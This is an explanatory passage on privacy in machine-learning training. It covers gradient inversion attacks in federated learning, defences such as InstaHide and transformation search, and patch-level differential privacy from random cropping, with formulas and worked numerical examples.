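The original InstaHide paper showed only that specific attacks failed. Differential privacy also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the bound proved for DP-InstaHide is far too weak to be useful at practical noise levels.

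### Gradient inversion in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals keep their images and send only gradients to a server, which combines them to update a shared model. This sounds private, but a gradient can contain the whole image. Take a first layer that computes $z = Wx + b$ from an image $x$. The gradients for one row of its weights and the matching bias are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_k} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}\,x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_k} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k}$$

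Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the image exactly, as long as the bias gradient isn't zero. If three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 and the bias gradient is 0.4, the weight gradients are 0.08, 0.28 and 0.20, and dividing them by 0.4 returns the pixels.

Convolutional layers and batches of several images make this shortcut harder to use. The server can instead start from a random picture $x'$ and adjust it until its gradient matches the one that the participant sent:

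$$\min_{x'} \; \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x'), y) - g \big\rVert^2$$

This is called gradient inversion.

In *Privacy-preserving Collaborative Learning with Automatic Transformation Search* (2020), Gao, Guo and colleagues proposed that participants transform their images before computing the gradients. An automatic search chooses the transformations by measuring how well they protect the image and how much they harm the model. Gao and colleagues report that the chosen transformations defeated existing reconstruction attacks with little loss of accuracy. A 2021 survey, *Robust and Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning*, describes the approach as much more efficient than cryptography, but classes it among the defences supported by experiments rather than proof.

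Even without running an attack, there is reason to doubt this kind of protection, because the gradient of a transformed image still contains information about that image, and a shifted or darkened photograph of a face is usually still recognisable. The defence therefore relies on making the server's search fail, which resembles gradient masking.

Balunović and colleagues took up the question of stronger attacks in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage* (2021). The best possible attacker would look for the image that is most probable given the gradient:

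$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x \;\big[\log p(g \mid x) + \log p(x)\big]$$

The first term measures how well an image explains the gradient, and the second measures how plausible the image is. Earlier attacks approximate this formula with different assumptions about the two terms. For instance, if the gradient carries Gaussian noise, the first term becomes the squared distance that the server minimises above. A defence that stops one of these attacks may fail against another. Balunović and colleagues tested several heuristic defences, including transformation search, and found them ineffective against stronger attacks.

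DP-SGD doesn't hide participants' gradients from the server if the server is the one adding the noise. Participants can clip and add noise themselves, but each must then add enough to hide their own contribution. With 100 participants, the noise in the total is ten times as large as if a trusted server had added it once. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum of the gradients can avoid much of this extra noise, but they take more computation and communication.

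### Augmentation for accuracy or for protection

A poorly chosen transformation lowers accuracy in De and colleagues' method and in DP-Mix, but the clipping and noise still protect the training images. InstaHide and transformation search rely on the transformation itself to protect the images, so an attacker can recover them if it fails.

Augmentation can provide protection with a proof if the secret is small enough. Durmaz, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping*, consider photographs in which only a small patch is private, such as a licence plate. A random crop often misses the patch, and the gradient then contains nothing about it. In a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a 100-pixel square crop touches a 10-pixel square patch in the centre with a probability of

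$$\left(\frac{100 + 10 - 1}{1000 - 100 + 1}\right)^2 \approx 1.5\%$$

If each batch includes 1% of the images, the patch can affect only about one step in 7,000. Durmaz and colleagues prove that privacy accounting can use this lower rate, so the engineer can add less noise or train for longer without changing the training code. On the Cityscapes street scenes, using the lower rate improved a standard measure of segmentation quality by over 40% on average for one network, although results varied between runs.

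Adding noise directly to the pixels worked far less well. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1,000, on pixel values from 0 to 255, gave weaker privacy than DP-SGD with random crops.

The cropping guarantee covers what the patch shows, but not whether the photograph was in the training set. It also depends on the patch size the engineer assumes, and overstates the protection if the private area is larger. In the same example, 450-pixel crops raise the probability of touching the patch to 69%, which removes most of the benefit. Standard CIFAR-10 crops bring no benefit because they always include the middle of the picture.
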